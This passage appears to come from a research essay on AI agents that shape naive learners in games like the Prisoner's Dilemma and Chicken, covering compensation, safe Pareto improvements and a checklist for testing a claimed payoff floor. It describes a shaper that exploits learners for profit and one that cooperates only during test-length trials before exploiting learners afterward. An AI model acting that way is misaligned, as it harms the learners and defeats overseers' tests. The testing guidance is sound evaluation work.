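The designer could require the shaper's operator to repay learners' losses instead of preventing them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the operator would pay an exploited learner 0.90 per round and keep 3.06, which is more than the 3 it would earn from cooperation. A shaper trained to maximise its income after compensation would therefore exploit every learner, and every learner would end up with exactly 1. Adding a surcharge of more than about 7% to the repayment would make cooperation the better choice.

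Repayment helps only if it reaches someone who can benefit from it. If the designer adds it to the reward that the learner trains on, the learner may learn that being exploited earns reward. Paying the learner's owner avoids this. The operator also has to be able to pay, so the designer could ask it to deposit 1 point per round in advance, which covers the largest possible shortfall.

A floor is harder to set when learners have different prospects. In Chicken, topping everyone up to the average baseline would give half of them too much and the rest too little.

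### Improving on the default without predicting it

Some agreements make everyone at least as well off as they would have been, although nobody knows how well off that is. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study people who let representatives play a game for them and can't predict the result. If $\Pi(\Gamma)$ is the outcome when the representatives play game $\Gamma$, a changed game $\Gamma^s$ is a *safe Pareto improvement* if

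$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s))\ge u_i(\Pi(\Gamma))\quad\text{for every player } i\text{, with certainty}$$

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or give way, and can do either with or without an army. Having an army is always better, so both raise one, and if both make demands, they go to war. The countries could instead agree to tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before. If one side would have given way, it still does, but if the countries would have gone to war, they now have only a harmless dispute. Neither country needs to estimate how likely war was.

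This reasoning assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does), and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if, once these actions are removed, the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs.

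Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between players. They use a version of Chicken in which one player can also concede, which gives that player 0 and the other 8. That player would never concede, because swerving always gives that player more, but conceding produces the highest total payoff. The players agree to play Chicken with tokens that have no effect of their own, and commit to real moves and payments that depend on the result of the token game. Each payoff $v$ becomes $0.5v+2.5$.

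| Result with tokens | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first player goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second player goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player goes straight, the second actually concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8 points. A player that would have won gets as much as before, and a player that would have lost gets 2 points more. An average floor doesn't ensure that no player ends up worse off, because one player's gain can offset another's loss.

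Not every game allows this. In ShapeLLM's Chicken, every outcome except a crash already gives the highest total payoff, 4, so one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems rules out an improvement through payments between the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a contract to an outsider instead. The players always choose a real outcome worth 4 in total, use payments to reproduce the original payoffs, and give the outsider whatever is left over, which is 14 points after a crash with tokens and nothing otherwise. If the outsider expects each player to go straight one time in seven, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth about 0.29. The outsider pays that price in advance and bears the risk, and the players share the money.

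A learner that only updates from experience can't sign an agreement, so a shaper may get the most use from a version in which only the stronger side commits. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two robots that share a resource. By default, one robot steals and gets 1, while the other guards the resource and gets 2. If the first robot commits not to steal, the other does best by giving it free access, and both get 4. A no-regret learner in the second robot's place would eventually find this reply. Other variants require less of the parties in advance. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), players submit programs that replace an inefficient outcome with one that is better for both, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

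The assumption that similar games lead to similar play is doubtful for learners. In ShapeLLM's Chicken, changing the letters that stood for one player's moves reversed which player won. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can matter, and suggest including any relevant context in the description of the game. Rescaling the payoffs could also matter, because it changes the size of a naive learner's updates. A designer relying on a safe Pareto improvement should therefore check that learners reach corresponding outcomes in both games.

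A shaper also has little reason of its own to choose such an improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player who can commit should still care about the other player's payoff because the other player may retaliate, much as people reject unfair offers in experiments, but a naive learner doesn't retaliate. When several improvements are available, the parties may also disagree about which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in random games that payments make improvements much more common but tend to make this choice harder.

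### Testing a claimed floor

Anyone who claims that a shaper meets a floor should first say which of these guarantees they mean. A convincing test would include the following checks.

| Check | What the tester does | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline fixed in advance | Writes down the default opponent, the period, the floor and any tolerance before training begins | A baseline that someone lowered or chose after seeing the results |
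| One frozen policy | Tests the exact policy that learners will meet | A guarantee that holds only for a mixture of saved policies |
| Fresh learners of unseen kinds | Includes learning algorithms, starting policies and move labels that were absent from training | A shaper that treats only familiar learners well |
| Unshaped controls | Assigns similar learners at random to the default opponent during the same test | An outdated baseline, or a loss with some other cause |
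| Results by learner | Reports the full range of payoffs and the breach rate for each kind | Losses hidden by other learners' gains |
| Results by period | Reports every episode, and follows learners after the trial | Early generosity followed by exploitation, and lasting damage |
| Stated confidence level | Reports the number of learners, the margin of error and every failed attempt | A lucky pass from a small sample or repeated tries |

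Looking at individual results can expose a crude shaper after only a few tests. If a shaper exploits 69% of learners, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the first four test learners ends near 0.10. Rare exploitation takes many more learners to rule out. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of learners fall below the floor, the tester must test about 300 learners and find none below it. If the claim covers several kinds of learner, the tester needs about 300 of each kind.

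The controls would not detect a shaper that only swapped the winners and losers in Chicken, though comparing learners with the same starting policy would reveal some of these swaps.

The test trials should also be as long as real ones and look the same to the shaper. Otherwise a shaper could pass by cooperating for the length of a test and exploiting its learners only after that.
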